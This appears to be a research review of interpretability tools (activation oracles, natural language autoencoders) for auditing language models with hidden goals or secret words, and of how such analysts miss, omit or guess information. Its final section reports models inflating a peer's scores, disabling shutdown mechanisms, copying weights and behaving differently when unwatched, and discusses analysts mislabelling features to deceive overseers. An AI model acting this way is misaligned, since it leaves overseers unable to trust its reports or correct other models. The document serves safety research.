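Counting near misses, such as "foliage" for "leaf", raises the scores for hints to 99%, 86% and 51% but doesn't change their order. "Leaf" was affected most, with exact scores of 90%, 49% and 14%.

Only part of the loss is specific to the hidden word. With hints, training on any Taboo model lowered the oracle's score by 23 points, and training on a model with the same word lowered it by another 36. With neutral replies, nearly all the loss came from training on any Taboo model, whatever its word. The general loss would matter just as much to an auditor as the word-specific blind spot that Bersia and Gaintseva emphasise.

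They also tested a model that was hiding both "leaf" and "moon". The oracle from the "leaf" model gave "leaf" a probability of 1% and "moon" 24%, while the oracle from the "moon" model gave "leaf" 7% and "moon" 14%. The oracle trained on the original model gave "leaf" 6% and "moon" 32%. Both specialised oracles read the same activations, so the difference between their results must come from the oracles.

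### Present in the activations but not reported

An oracle might miss the word because the word never enters its computation, or because it enters but is lost before the oracle answers. Bersia and Gaintseva looked inside the oracles to find out which happens.

Probes trained on the oracles' own activations at layer 33 of 36 predicted which of the five words the target was hiding. When the target was giving hints, the probes were right about 93% of the time for the specialised oracles and 94% for the oracle trained on the original model, compared with 20% for guessing. The information that distinguishes the five targets was therefore still present near the specialised oracles' final layer.

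However, the probes may have succeeded by identifying the fine-tuned copy rather than the word, because each word had its own copies and examples from the same copies appeared in both the training and the test data. One reason to suspect this is that when Bersia and Gaintseva trained similar probes on the targets' activations, accuracy was above 98% even for unrelated questions, where no oracle ever named the word.

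Researchers can look for the word more directly with a vocabulary readout. A language model's last step turns its final activation into a score for every token it could write next, about 152,000 of them for Qwen3-8B. The readout applies the same step to an earlier activation to show where a given word ranks. When a target was hinting at "leaf", the word typically ranked 3rd at layer 33 of the oracle trained on the original model, 68th in the "moon" oracle and 8,788th in the "leaf" oracle. The word ranked only slightly lower in the specialised oracles at early layers, but the gap widened sharply at later ones.

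The most direct evidence comes from Bersia and Gaintseva, who undid the oracle's training six layers at a time, returning those layers to the original Qwen3-8B. Doing this to layers 18 to 23 multiplied the probability of the hidden word by between 1.5 and 3 for all five oracles. For "wave", it rose from 13% to about 37%, still well short of the 64% from the oracle trained on the original model. Undoing the changes in the first six layers eliminated the correct answer, presumably because the oracle needs those changes to read activations at all.

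So the word, or at least a strong trace of it, reaches the oracle, but training has changed the middle layers in a way that keeps it out of the answer. Bersia and Gaintseva did not identify the exact computation that does this.

An auditor who threw out the oracle's low-confidence answers would still keep many of the wrong ones. In the hint condition, the "leaf" oracle gave its top answer a probability of 86% on average, but gave "leaf" only 28%. The oracle trained on the original model was slightly less confident in its top answer (80%) and gave "leaf" 63%.

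### Why an oracle might learn this

Bersia and Gaintseva didn't test directly why the blind spot forms, but a plausible explanation is that the oracle learns to ignore the trace of the secret word. The word seems to leave this trace in most of the target's activations, whatever the conversation is about, but the word is never the right answer to a training question, so an oracle that ignores the trace will do better in training.

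As a simplified example, suppose an activation consists of two numbers, and hiding the word "moon" always adds 3 to the second. A text about cookery gives (1, 1) in the original model and (1, 4) in the "moon" model. An oracle trained only on the "moon" model learns that (1, 4) means cookery, which amounts to subtracting the 3. It has therefore discarded the only evidence by the time someone asks for the secret word. An oracle trained on the original model doesn't subtract the 3, so the difference remains detectable.

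If this is right, an analyst can come to leave out anything that stays constant in its training data. That would explain why the blind spot depends on the oracle's own word. It might also explain the general loss, since all the Taboo models hide a word, and that habit is constant too. The effect was also much smaller when Bersia and Gaintseva made half of the target's fine-tuning data ordinary conversation, which probably made the trace less constant. The scores for hints were then 78%, 73% and 66%.

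Training creates a similar incentive for an NLA to omit whatever stays the same. Training removed the remark about Carthage, which was the same in every summary, and a trait that is the same in every activation is probably just as useless to the reconstructor.

### Training an analyst on the suspect

This is a problem for auditors who take the seemingly careful step of training a new analyst on the activations of a model that may have a hidden goal. A goal that affects everything the model does would be present throughout the training data, and the more pervasive it is, the more likely the analyst is to treat it as background.

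An alternative is to train the analyst on the model as it was before the suspicious training, then apply it to the suspect. Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, show that this can work. They applied the four NLAs that Anthropic has released for open models, without further training, to copies of those models that were each hiding the word "moon", "ship" or "snow". The explanations stated the secret word at 14% to 27% of token positions. Some of those positions came after exactly the same text in all three copies of a model. At these, the explanations stated the right word 12% to 25% of the time and another copy's word at most 2.8% of the time, so the NLAs can't have been guessing from the text. The experiment did not include NLAs trained on the word-hiding copies, so it doesn't show that those would have done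 worse.

Anthropic already does something similar. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues usually train their NLAs on early versions of a Claude model and report that the NLAs carry over well to later versions, though the researchers haven't studied this carefully. But if the goal appeared early in training, there may be no version without it to train the NLA on.

The NLA that helped Fraser-Taliante and colleagues' agent find the planted motive in Claude Haiku 3.5 is a clear counterexample, because it began as a copy of the suspect model. It may have succeeded because the motive was not equally visible everywhere. The revealing explanations appeared most often at the token that opens the assistant's turn, so the motive was still worth mentioning there.

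The Taboo study is a limited basis for general rules. It covers five everyday words and one model with 8 billion parameters, and a secret word is much simpler than a goal. Bersia and Gaintseva also inserted the activations at layer 18 of the oracle, whereas Karvonen and colleagues insert them at an early layer, and nobody knows whether this matters. For targets trained to refuse requests for the word, the scores for hints were 44%, 39% and 37%, so there was hardly any word-specific effect. For "wave", the matching oracle even scored higher than the other specialised ones, 29% to 24%.

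Evidence from less artificial tasks is weaker. *Current activation oracles are hard to use* tested whether an oracle could tell which of two answers the target was about to give, using activations from just before the answer. The oracle scored 0.55, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A probe on the same activations scored 0.77 at a related task, telling answers that flattered the user from those that didn't. This only hints that the oracle missed information in the activations, because the two tasks differ and the probe's score comes from its own training examples.

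### Information that may not go into words

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise the possibility that a model can't describe its own backdoor trigger. This would be a different kind of omission, because the analyst would never have been able to put the trigger into words, rather than having learned to ignore it.

Other tools can sometimes find such triggers. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examines Gaperon, a family of English and French models whose developers planted harmless triggers. Certain words make the model continue an English text in another language, up to 99% of the time. SAEs let the researchers look separately for features that recognise the trigger and features that change the language. The paper suggests that SAEs may pick up rare triggers that ordinary probes miss. Models like these would also make a good test for verbalizers, because the right answer is known.

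An experiment by Bazzani and Mossing suggests that verbalizers are less limited than one might fear. They asked Qwen3-8B to guess a blogger's age, the period of a book or the native language of an essay's writer, using 32 wordings. With almost every wording, Qwen did better when it read an NLA's explanations of its activations than when it read the text itself. The NLA had started as a copy of Qwen, but its explanations contained information that Qwen couldn't or wouldn't give when asked. But these are ordinary facts about a text, and a trigger may be harder to put into words.

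A trigger may also be missing from the activations that an auditor reads. Bazzani and Mossing ran into this problem in a test with misleading hints. They showed Qwen 31 multiple-choice questions, with a black square beside the right answer to the first 30 and beside a wrong answer to the last. When Qwen got the last question wrong, they tested whether one could tell from the NLA's explanation if Qwen would have answered correctly without the square. None of their improvements to the NLA helped, and neither did training beyond the first 100 steps.

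Bazzani and Mossing suspect that activations contain little information about what a model would have done in other circumstances. If so, an activation from a conversation without the trigger may contain no information about the trigger, and no analyst could report it. They contrast this with two problems that better training might fix. In the first, the activation contains the information but the reward doesn't favour mentioning it. In the second, the reward does favour mentioning it, but the verbalizer hasn't yet learned how. Secret words seem to be an example of the second, since NLAs kept getting better at naming them for most of training.

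### Reading the wrong layer

An NLA normally reads one layer, so it can miss information that is easier to find at another depth. In the audit of Claude Haiku 3.5, the successful NLA read a layer just before the middle of the model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tried NLAs that read a layer two-thirds of the way through. Their output often mentioned the model's individual biases, but not that the model was exploiting flaws in its grading.

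Someone using only the later layer could have learned that the model tends to put chocolate in recipes, and written a detailed, fairly accurate report that omitted the most important finding. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had an advantage because earlier researchers had already found a feature for these grading flaws near the middle of the model, but an auditor facing an unknown goal has no such guide. Torrielli and colleagues note that all four of the released NLAs read a single layer about two-thirds of the way through the model.

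Bazzani and Mossing found the same kind of gap in Qwen3-8B. They trained their standard NLA on layer 24 of 36, but it named six Taboo words, including "snow" and "flag", more reliably when they gave it activations from an earlier layer. They then built an NLA that reads layers 8 to 35 together. It found these words more often than the standard NLA and did about as well or better on the other tests.

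Even if the NLA reads every layer, it may not report what each one contains. Its reconstructor still predicts only layer 24, so training does little to make the verbalizer mention anything that doesn't help with that prediction. Bazzani and Mossing tried making the reconstructor predict several layers and saw no clear benefit.

### Reading too few tokens

Explanations take a lot of compute, so auditors often read only a sample of tokens. Anthropic's blackmail test shows how this can go wrong. In the test, a model at a simulated company learns that an engineer plans to shut it down and is having an affair. The test checks whether the model threatens to expose him. Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes wrote in its response that the situation looked like a test.

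Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from each response and counted the model as suspicious if suspicion appeared in any of the 50 NLA explanations. They found suspicion in fewer responses this way than from the model's own words. So the NLA, which was supposed to reveal thoughts the model didn't express, missed some of the suspicion in its written responses.

Part of the reason is sampling. The responses were thousands of tokens long, and the remark about a test took up only a small part. If one explanation in 100 would mention the suspicion, a random sample of 50 has about a 60% chance (0.99⁵⁰) of missing it. Reducing that chance to 5% takes about 300 explanations.

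A larger sample might not have been enough, though. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also read the explanations for tokens right next to the remark. Those didn't mention a test either, and the researchers don't know why.

One in 100 is not an unusually low rate. Torrielli and colleagues generated an explanation for every token in four sets of transcripts, 4.7 million in all, and had a language model judge whether each explanation was about the relevant threat. In three of the sets, one each for secret words, lies, and malicious instructions hidden in a prompt, 1% to 30% of explanations were about the threat. In the fourth set, 68% to 86% were, but its prompts told the model to guard an access code, so an explanation could count even when nobody was attacking.

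Choosing the tokens well makes a large difference. Torrielli and colleagues trained a simple ranker that uses only a token's place in the chat, such as whether it belongs to the user's message or to the markers just before the reply. The table shows the rate at which reading 5% of the tokens turned up at least one relevant explanation, as a share of the rate for reading all of them.

| Threat | Tokens chosen by the ranker | Random tokens |
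|---|---|---|
| Hidden instructions | 99.5% | 76.1% |
| Secret words | 95.8% | 59.4% |

The ranker reached 81.3% for lies, whose signs are spread over the conversation. An auditor who looks for recurring claims needs more than one relevant explanation. When Torrielli and colleagues required three relevant explanations instead of one, the ranker's results fell to 78.5% for hidden instructions and 56.8% for secret words.

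The ranker also had advantages that a real auditor might lack. It learned from labelled examples of the same threat, and the threat always appeared in the same part of the conversation within each set of transcripts. The transcripts were short, typically 74 to 264 tokens, while an agent's transcript can run to many thousands.

Another way to save money is to average the activations of neighbouring tokens and explain the average, but this can hide a brief signal. A signal at one token makes up only 1/64 of an average over 64. Bazzani and Mossing found that secret words became harder to find as the window grew, because they show up mainly at the start of the assistant's turn. In another test, Qwen had to look up a fact with a broken tool and made the fact up. Signs of the invention ran through the whole passage, so averaging made them easier to find until the window was longer than the passage.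 The best window depends on how long the signal lasts, which an auditor looking for an unknown goal can't know beforehand. Training an NLA on averages over windows of up to 256 tokens reduced the loss for secret words.

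## Is a model the best analyst of itself?

Most verbalizers start as copies of the model they read, and they usually do better than verbalizers built from a different model, according to the survey by Barez and colleagues. This may be because a copy uses the same numbers for the same things, so it needs no translation. Another possible reason is privileged access, where a model can explain itself better than an equally trained outsider can. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) compares privileged access to hunger, which you can notice in yourself without watching your own behaviour.

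An auditor should care which reason is right. An outside analyst could learn to translate, but it could not acquire the target's self-knowledge.

### Why verbalizers start as copies

The simplest reason to use a copy of the target model as the analyst is that it can take in the target's activations without conversion. An activation is a list of numbers whose length depends on the model, and a copy uses lists of the same length as the target. The activation oracle in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) takes in the target's activations this way.

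The numbers also have to mean the same thing in the analyst and the target. Suppose two tiny models each represent a text with two numbers, one for sport and one for anger. If the first model puts sport first, a calm match report is (1, 0). If the second puts anger first, (1, 0) represents an angry text about something else. Real models use thousands of numbers, and separately trained models arrange them differently, but a copy of the target starts with the same arrangement.

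Even a copy of the model needs training before it can explain much. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that an untrained copy produced nonsense because it had never been given a middle-layer activation in place of a token. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) gave small untrained models a few examples and asked them to explain their own behaviour. The models' explanations matched the measured facts only 14% to 18% of the time.

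Barez and colleagues suggest that training brings out an ability the copy already has. They point to experiments in which a model sometimes noticed when researchers added a concept to its activations, though it had not been trained for the task. To find out whether this ability is special to the model, researchers train the target and an outsider on the same data and compare their explanations of the target.

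### Six ways to explain Llama

*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* compares how well Llama-3.1-8B and other models explain Llama-3.1-8B's internal features. The researchers took labeled SAE features from the model's layers and trained several explainers to write a feature's label when given its direction. The explainers included Llama-3.1-8B itself, its predecessor Llama-3-8B, Alibaba's similar-sized Qwen3-8B, and the much larger Llama-3.1-70B.

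Qwen and the 70B model also needed a projection, a grid of learned weights that converts the target's numbers into ones the explainer can use.

The researchers tested the explainers on new features and on two kinds of input absent from the explanation training: full activations and differences between two activations. A difference, for example between the activations for "Paris is the capital of" and "Rome is the capital of", isolates the effect of one change. For features, a language model judged how well each explanation matched the existing label. For the other two, the score is the correlation between a simulator's predictions and the real activations, as in neuron labelling. All scores are out of 100.

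| Explainer | New features | Full activations | Activation differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, all weights trained | 76.2 | 49.7 | 32.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, adapter trained | 76.0 | 50.6 | 34.0 |
| Llama-3-8B, all weights trained | 77.0 | 49.3 | 32.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, all weights trained | 70.3 | 21.1 | 12.3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, adapter trained, random starting projection | 63.9 | 12.6 | 12.2 |
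| Llama-3.1-70B, adapter trained, pre-trained projection | 74.1 | 33.8 | 20.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, untrained, best of five attempts | 40.1 | 43.3 | 21.0 |

Llama explained its own full activations more than twice as well as Qwen did, and about four times as well as the 70B model with a random starting projection. But Qwen was only six points behind Llama on new features. Qwen had learned to label the kind of input it trained on, but little of that carried over to full activations. Llama explained full activations fairly well even without training, presumably because they were already in the format it uses.

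The two 70B rows test this idea. In the second, the researchers pre-trained the projection before the explanation training began. They ran the same ordinary web text through both models and chose the projection Π that made this distance as small as possible:

‖h_E − Π·h_T‖

Here h_T is the target's activation and h_E is the explainer's own. This step only lines up the two sets of activations and doesn't teach the explainer what the target's features mean.

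Lining up the two models' coordinate systems with a linear projection closed 56% of the 70B model's gap to the adapter-trained Llama-3.1-8B on full activations, 39% on differences and 84% on new features. A large part of Llama's advantage therefore seems to come from a shared coordinate system. The remaining gap might reflect self-knowledge, but it might also come from the projection, since a linear projection can't translate perfectly between two models.

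Llama-3-8B's results are even stronger evidence for the coordinate explanation. Llama-3-8B is the target's predecessor, yet it explained the target as well as the target explained itself. If the advantage came from information available only to the target, Llama-3-8B should have done worse. Explainers also did better the more their activations resembled the target's.

The target model learned from much less data than Qwen. With 1,024 training features per layer (0.8% of the total), it reached 89% of its final score on full activations, while Qwen reached 46% of its own, much lower final score. Needing fewer labels saves money because labels are expensive. But the result is also consistent with the coordinate explanation, since Qwen had to learn the translation and the task together.

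The paper counts these results as privileged access, and they meet its definition because the target explained itself better than Qwen or the 70B model did. But they don't show that the target has any information about itself that a closely related model lacks.

### Can an outsider learn to read the target?

If coordinates are the main obstacle, a different model with enough training in translation should read the target nearly as well as a copy of the target would. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) tested this with an adapter that turns another model's activation into a form the analyst can read. This adapter sits between the two models, unlike the adapters above. The researchers first trained it on 469,000 examples to help the analyst reproduce the target's input text, then trained the adapter and analyst together on about 950,000 questions and answers.

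The researchers scored each answer by how similar its meaning was to a reference answer, with 1 being a perfect match. Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.379 when it read its own activations. On the same activations, Qwen3-4B, which is from a different family and half the size, scored 0.369, and Qwen3-14B scored 0.388. Across the target models, a model reading itself generally did slightly better than Qwen3-4B, but the researchers call the results largely comparable.

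The outside analyst was using the activations. When the researchers removed the adapter's output but kept the analyst's training, the analyst could still do some classification, where the question itself helps, but it was much worse at retrieving facts from the text.

With less preparation, a model can be much worse at reading another model's activations than that model is itself. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) trained Ministral-8B to answer questions directly from Llama's activations, with no separate translation stage. Ministral got at most 20% right in any of six categories of facts, while Llama got 41% to 84% when reading its own activations.

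A more capable model can sometimes analyze a target model better than a copy of the target can. In *SAEVerbalizer* (2026), a verbalizer with 27 billion parameters and an adapter described a 1-billion-parameter model's features better than a verbalizer made from the small model itself. For a 4-billion-parameter target, using the larger verbalizer gave no further gain.

These tests mostly measure how well an analyst recovers the content of a text or the label of a feature. They provide little evidence about whether a model has special knowledge of its own beliefs or reasons.

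### Predicting the target's behaviour

Behavioural tests avoid the coordinate problem because the explainer reads text rather than inserted activations. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* includes one, with Qwen3-8B as the target. The target answered multiple-choice questions that ended with a hint such as "Hint: B", and the explainers predicted whether removing the hint would change the answer, and to what. Qwen's predictions about itself were completely right 8.9% of the time before training and 83.4% after. Trained Llama's predictions about Qwen were right 58.1% of the time.

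Shared knowledge might explain this 25-point gap, though shared coordinates can't. A copy of Qwen can work out how it would answer without the hint, and Qwen would probably give the same answer. Llama may have learned different facts and so get different questions wrong. The copy can therefore succeed without examining how the hint affected Qwen's computation.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, report a smaller advantage across a wider range of models. They asked 18 models to make yes-or-no judgements, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and to explain them. Other models then predicted the answer for a similar case, such as a patient of a different age, with and without the explanation. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

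(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If predictors are right 70% of the time without an explanation and 80% with one, the score is 0.1 / 0.3, or 33%.

Mayne and colleagues then replaced each explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. They did this for the top three models in each of five families. Self-explanations scored 30% to 36%, and the replacements scored 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points lower. The difference was statistically clear in every family, even when the outside model was stronger.

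The researchers acknowledge that some of this advantage may come from a model's access to its own written reasoning. That can't explain the result for the Gemma 3 models, which don't reason before answering, but their advantage was also the smallest. The comparison also favors the self-explanations more than it may seem to, because the replacement explanation came from a model that had reached the same answer, not from an analyst that had studied the target. Even so, the replacements delivered about 90% of the benefit.

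In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) gave the outsider a fairer chance. Tools that read activations did not help an agent predict behaviour in the paper's main experiment, and the test of privileged access did not use them.

It used unexpected behaviours that the researchers had found in ordinary conversations. For instance, Gemma-3-27B said that a piece of code returned numbers from 2 to 9, when the real range was 2 to 11. It got the range wrong in 26 of 30 responses, but in only one of 30 after the researchers renamed the code's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". The researchers turned many experiments like this into yes-or-no questions about whether a given change to the prompt would change the behaviour.

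The researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 23,944 such questions about Qwen, and trained both again on the same number about Llama. They then tested both models on well over 1,000 new questions about each model. If privileged access helped, each model should have beaten the other on questions about itself, but neither did. Claude Opus 4.8, which had no training on questions about either model, did about as well as the trained models or slightly better.

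One objection is that training changes a model, so a model trained to explain itself learns to explain the model as it was before that training. Karvonen and colleagues trained another version of Qwen with a penalty for changing its ordinary behaviour. The penalty kept its behaviour nearly the same but didn't improve its predictions.

The researchers aren't sure why their result differs from the hint experiment, which used essentially the same pair of models. The effect may be fragile, since an earlier study with GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B also found no advantage on hints. Alternatively, their questions may be so varied that both models were still learning the target's general habits, in which case any benefit from self-knowledge would appear only with more data.

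Another possible explanation is shared knowledge. It should help a copy a great deal in predicting the target's answer to a multiple-choice question, but less in predicting whether renaming a parameter would prevent an unusual mistake. Nobody has tested this explanation, but it would account for both results without any special ability to look inward.

### Can a model tell its own temperature?

Sampling temperature controls how randomly a model chooses its next token. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025) asked models to write a sentence about elephants and then judge whether their temperature was high or low. Some judged correctly, and the paper counted this as a minimal kind of introspection because the temperature had influenced the report.

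Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, consider this standard too low. A person who wakes up and is shown a thermometer reading taken while they slept can correctly report a fever without introspection. They require introspection to be more reliable than any process an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less.

Four GPT and Gemini models, tested at temperatures from 0 to 2, nearly always reported a high temperature after writing a "crazy" sentence and a low one after writing a "factual" sentence, whatever the real setting. In a second experiment, the models judged their own temperature no better than they judged other models' temperatures, and no better than chance.

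This result is clear evidence that a plausible self-report can come from general knowledge about language models. It is weaker evidence about self-reports of activations, because temperature is applied to the model's output scores after the main computation. A model could infer its temperature by noticing that it had written words it considered unlikely, but these models apparently didn't. We can't tell from this result whether a model could report a plan or suspicion present in its activations.

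Even the hint result may not count as introspection by the stricter standard. An outsider who can use the target could ask it the same question without the hint, which takes about as much effort as asking for a prediction and gives a more reliable answer.

### Reading the target or guessing

A verbalizer can give a correct description without reporting anything specific to the target. It may recover the input text from the activations and answer from its own knowledge. Li and colleagues tested whether the usual benchmarks can detect this.

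One benchmark gives the target a subject, such as the United States, and asks the verbalizer for a related fact, such as the currency. The researchers tested Patchscopes, which involves no training, and a verbalizer trained with LatentQA, the method that activation oracles developed from. They then gave the same model the original text and the question, but no activations.

For Llama, the LatentQA verbalizer averaged 64% over six categories of facts, Patchscopes averaged 38%, and the model given only the text averaged 64%. For Ministral, the figures were 61%, 27% and 68%. A verbalizer could therefore do well without learning anything about the target beyond its input.

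In practice, the verbalizer doesn't receive the input text, so Li and colleagues checked whether it could recover enough of it to answer the questions. They trained a separate model to reconstruct the text from Llama's activations, then asked an ordinary copy of Llama to answer from the reconstruction. This copy got 82% of the currency questions right, compared with 79% for the LatentQA verbalizer. It did about as well or better in three of the other five categories and worse in the two about athletes. The benchmark therefore can't rule out that the verbalizer works by reconstructing the text, though these results don't prove that it does.

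The researchers then gave the target and the analyst different knowledge. They invented people with a home country, a favourite food and four other attributes, and trained a target on biographies and interviews about them. In one version, the attributes fitted the names, so someone with a Japanese-sounding name might come from Japan. In another, they shuffled the attributes between people. In a third, both the people and the attributes were fantasy.

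The table shows the LatentQA verbalizer's accuracy, averaged over the six attributes.

| Attributes | Who had learned them | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Fit the names | Target only | 33% |
| Shuffled | Target only | 4% |
| Fantasy | Target only | 0% |
| Fantasy, fewer possible answers | Target and analyst | 24% |
| Fantasy, fewer possible answers | Analyst only | 27% |

When the attributes fitted the names, the verbalizer seemed to read the target's knowledge with some success. Shuffling the attributes removed nearly all of that success, even though the target had learned the shuffled facts. The verbalizer's answers then matched the original attributes better than the shuffled ones, so it was apparently guessing from the names.

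The last two rows are even more worrying, because the verbalizer did as well when the target had never learned about the people as when it had. An auditor who saw only the answers could have mistaken the verbalizer's knowledge for the target's.

However, the target's activations may have contained little about the attributes. A probe trained on those activations got only about 25% right, similar to the verbalizer. A model can learn that someone likes a certain food without representing that preference whenever the person's name appears. This might account for the 0%, but the analyst was still wrong to attribute its own facts to the target.

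Li and colleagues used models with 8 billion parameters and older verbalizers. Later work shows that some verbalizers read more than the text. After three copies of a model processed the same text, one of Torrielli and colleagues' NLAs named different secret words for them. Guessing can't explain the difference, since the text and the NLA's own knowledge were the same each time.

Bazzani and Mossing's test with bloggers, books and essays suggests the same conclusion. If the NLA had only recovered the text, it should not have helped Qwen do better than Qwen did with the text itself.

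### Why accuracy can't settle the matter

When the analyst and the target share their weights, the analyst often gives the same answer whether it reads the target's activations or guesses. Suppose an auditor asks what the target believes the capital of Australia is. The target and its copy both believe it is Canberra, so the copy will be right even if it ignores the activation.

A simple formula shows how much this can hide. Let r be the share of questions on which the analyst successfully reads the target. On the rest it guesses, and g is the chance that a guess matches the target's belief. Then:

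accuracy = r + (1 − r) × g

Suppose, for illustration, that a copy's guesses match the target 95% of the time and an unrelated model's match 50% of the time.

| | Copy | Unrelated model |
|---|---|---|
| Never reads the target | 95% | 50% |
| Reads it on half of the questions | 97.5% | 75% |

On a test of 200 questions, chance could easily explain the copy's 2.5-point difference, but not the unrelated model's 25-point difference. The copy has the higher accuracy in both rows, but its score is almost no evidence of whether it reads the target at all.

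If a copy's guesses match the target's beliefs, they are still correct information about the target. That is good enough for some questions, such as what the target generally knows about chemistry.

But an auditor usually uses activations to find out what is different about a particular moment or model, and a copy that guesses is most likely to be wrong about those differences. It will give its usual answer even when the target has formed an unusual suspicion about a user. If the copy predates the target's hidden goal, its guesses will describe the harmless earlier model.

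Li and colleagues therefore suggest testing on inputs where the analyst and the target would give different answers. If the analyst receives the target's activations and its answer changes to match the target's, it is probably reading those activations. The test with three hidden words comes close to this design, because only the target changes.

### Which model should the analyst start from?

If an auditor trains an NLA for a suspect model in the usual way, the verbalizer and the reconstructor both start as copies of the suspect. They use exactly the same internal coordinates as the suspect, but they may also share its inability to describe something, or whatever leads it to hide it.

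The reconstructor may fail to correct this. Suppose the suspect strongly associates a harmless phrase about gardening with its hidden goal. The verbalizer could write the phrase, and the reconstructor could recover the activation from it because it has the same association. The reconstruction would be good, but a person reading the explanation would learn only about gardening. The warm start on another model's summaries may make this failure less likely, and the NLA that started from Claude Haiku 3.5 did expose the planted motive.

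Bersia and Gaintseva varied only the oracle's training data, not its starting weights, so their experiment doesn't show whether an oracle that also started from the suspect's weights would do worse or would benefit from its familiarity with the suspect.

An unrelated model is the most independent choice. With an adapter, it can read ordinary content nearly as well as a copy can, but it needs a separately trained adapter for each target and layer. Even with independent weights, an adapter trained only on the suspect's activations could develop the same kind of blind spot as those oracles.

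Starting the analyst from an earlier version of the suspect is a compromise that requires fewer resources. The analyst then shares most of the suspect's coordinates but lacks anything the suspect learned later. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) found that NLAs could read lightly fine-tuned versions of their original models without further training. Reconstruction became noticeably worse only for the largest model. Heavier training would presumably move the coordinates further.

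The same paper compares the two versions directly by subtracting the original model's activation from the fine-tuned model's and having the NLA describe the difference. Much of what the two models share cancels out, so the analyst should be less likely to report shared knowledge as a discovery. This method revealed the hidden word for most of the models trained to hide one. The most informative tokens came before the user's message, so the method could work before the model had written anything. On a harder task, detecting models that had become broadly misaligned after narrow training, it beat a baseline that used only behaviour but did not beat the best existing methods for comparing models.

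Llama-3-8B explained Llama-3.1-8B's activations as well as Llama-3.1-8B itself did. This suggests that an auditor may lose very little skill at reading activations by using a close relative of the audited model as the analyst. The test covered ordinary content and no hidden goals, but it gives little reason to accept the risks of building the analyst from the audited model when an earlier version is available.

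## Could the analyst cover for the model it studies?

An analyst could cover for its target, but the risk depends on the kind of analyst. A verbalizer trained only to encode activations has little opportunity to mislead and no obvious reason to, while an agent that audits a whole model has far more opportunity and might have a reason.

### What collusion would require

Suppose a target model has learned to steer customers towards one company's products and to hide this, and an auditor builds an analyst from a copy of it. The analyst can deliberately protect the target only if four things are true:

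1. It recognises signs of the hidden goal in what it reads, and can tell that reporting them would expose the target.
2. It has a motive, which here means only a tendency to prefer reports that keep the target out of trouble.
3. It can mislead without lowering its score.
4. Its account fits the target's behaviour, either because the two models communicate or because each arrives at the same policy alone.

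Collusion is tacit when copies of a model arrive at the same policy through their shared weights and habits, without communicating. A separate problem is that two models that train together may develop a private code, using words in a way that passes information between them but means nothing to a human reader. This can happen without either model having a motive.

It is difficult for an NLA's verbalizer to recognize which model it is studying and why. It receives one activation at a time, with a fixed prompt to act as an AI researcher investigating activation vectors. The prompt doesn't include the target's name or what will happen to the explanation. But the activation can contain clues. Some explanations of Claude Opus 4.6's activations included phrases such as "this is a safety evaluation context", so a verbalizer can detect that a test is under way. An activation oracle also receives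 a question, and a question about hidden goals reveals what the auditor is looking for.

A good score doesn't rule out deception. In a 2025 experiment, language models instructed to deceive an overseer mislabelled features and still scored well.

A verbalizer can also leave something out with little effect on the NLA's score. Suppose the hidden goal accounts for 2% of the variance at the tokens where it shows up, and it shows up at one token in 100. If the verbalizer never mentions it, the overall FVE falls by at most 0.0002, say from 0.7000 to 0.6998, which no auditor would notice. Training is more sensitive to the omission. For the open-model NLAs, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sampled several explanations of each activation and used an algorithm that favours the better ones in each group. If mentioning the goal helps the reconstructor, an explanation that mentions it can score up to 0.02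 higher on that activation than one that doesn't. A verbalizer that hid the goal would therefore lose a little reward each time during training, but it would face no penalty for hiding the goal afterwards.

An agent that can chat with the target can easily communicate with it, but a verbalizer has no such channel, so any collusion would probably be tacit. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) describes one form of tacit collusion that earlier researchers had hypothesised. A model working as a monitor might not report a malicious action if it inferred that a copy of itself had taken it and that the situation wasn't a test.

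The two failures are likely to coincide when the analyst is a copy of the model it studies. If one in ten models of some type learns to conceal a goal like this, a separately trained analyst of that type has a 10% chance of concealing it too. A copy of a model that conceals the goal always starts out with the same tendency, and the auditor has to hope that training it as an analyst removes it.

### Would a model want to protect another model?

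The most direct evidence of a motive comes from *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter and colleagues, 2026), which tested eight models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. In its scenarios, a "critic" model at a fictional company grades another model or manages the server that stores that model's weights. The critic learns how well the two have worked together. In one scenario, the company retires any model that scores below a threshold, and the critic grades 20 of the other model's outputs, which are bad enough to fail.

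The researchers staged these scenarios so that doing the job honestly would get the other model shut down, but they never told the critics to prevent the shutdown. All eight models sometimes protected the other model anyway, for example by inflating its scores, disabling the shutdown mechanism or copying its weights to another server. *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Gemini 3 Flash disabled the mechanism for a trusted peer in 99.7% of trials. In some cases a critic appeared to inflate the scores only when it believed people weren't watching. An analyst that did this would pass any test it recognised as a test.

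Claude Haiku 4.5 tended to refuse openly and called the shutdown unethical. An auditor can see a refusal, so it is much less dangerous than an inflated score.

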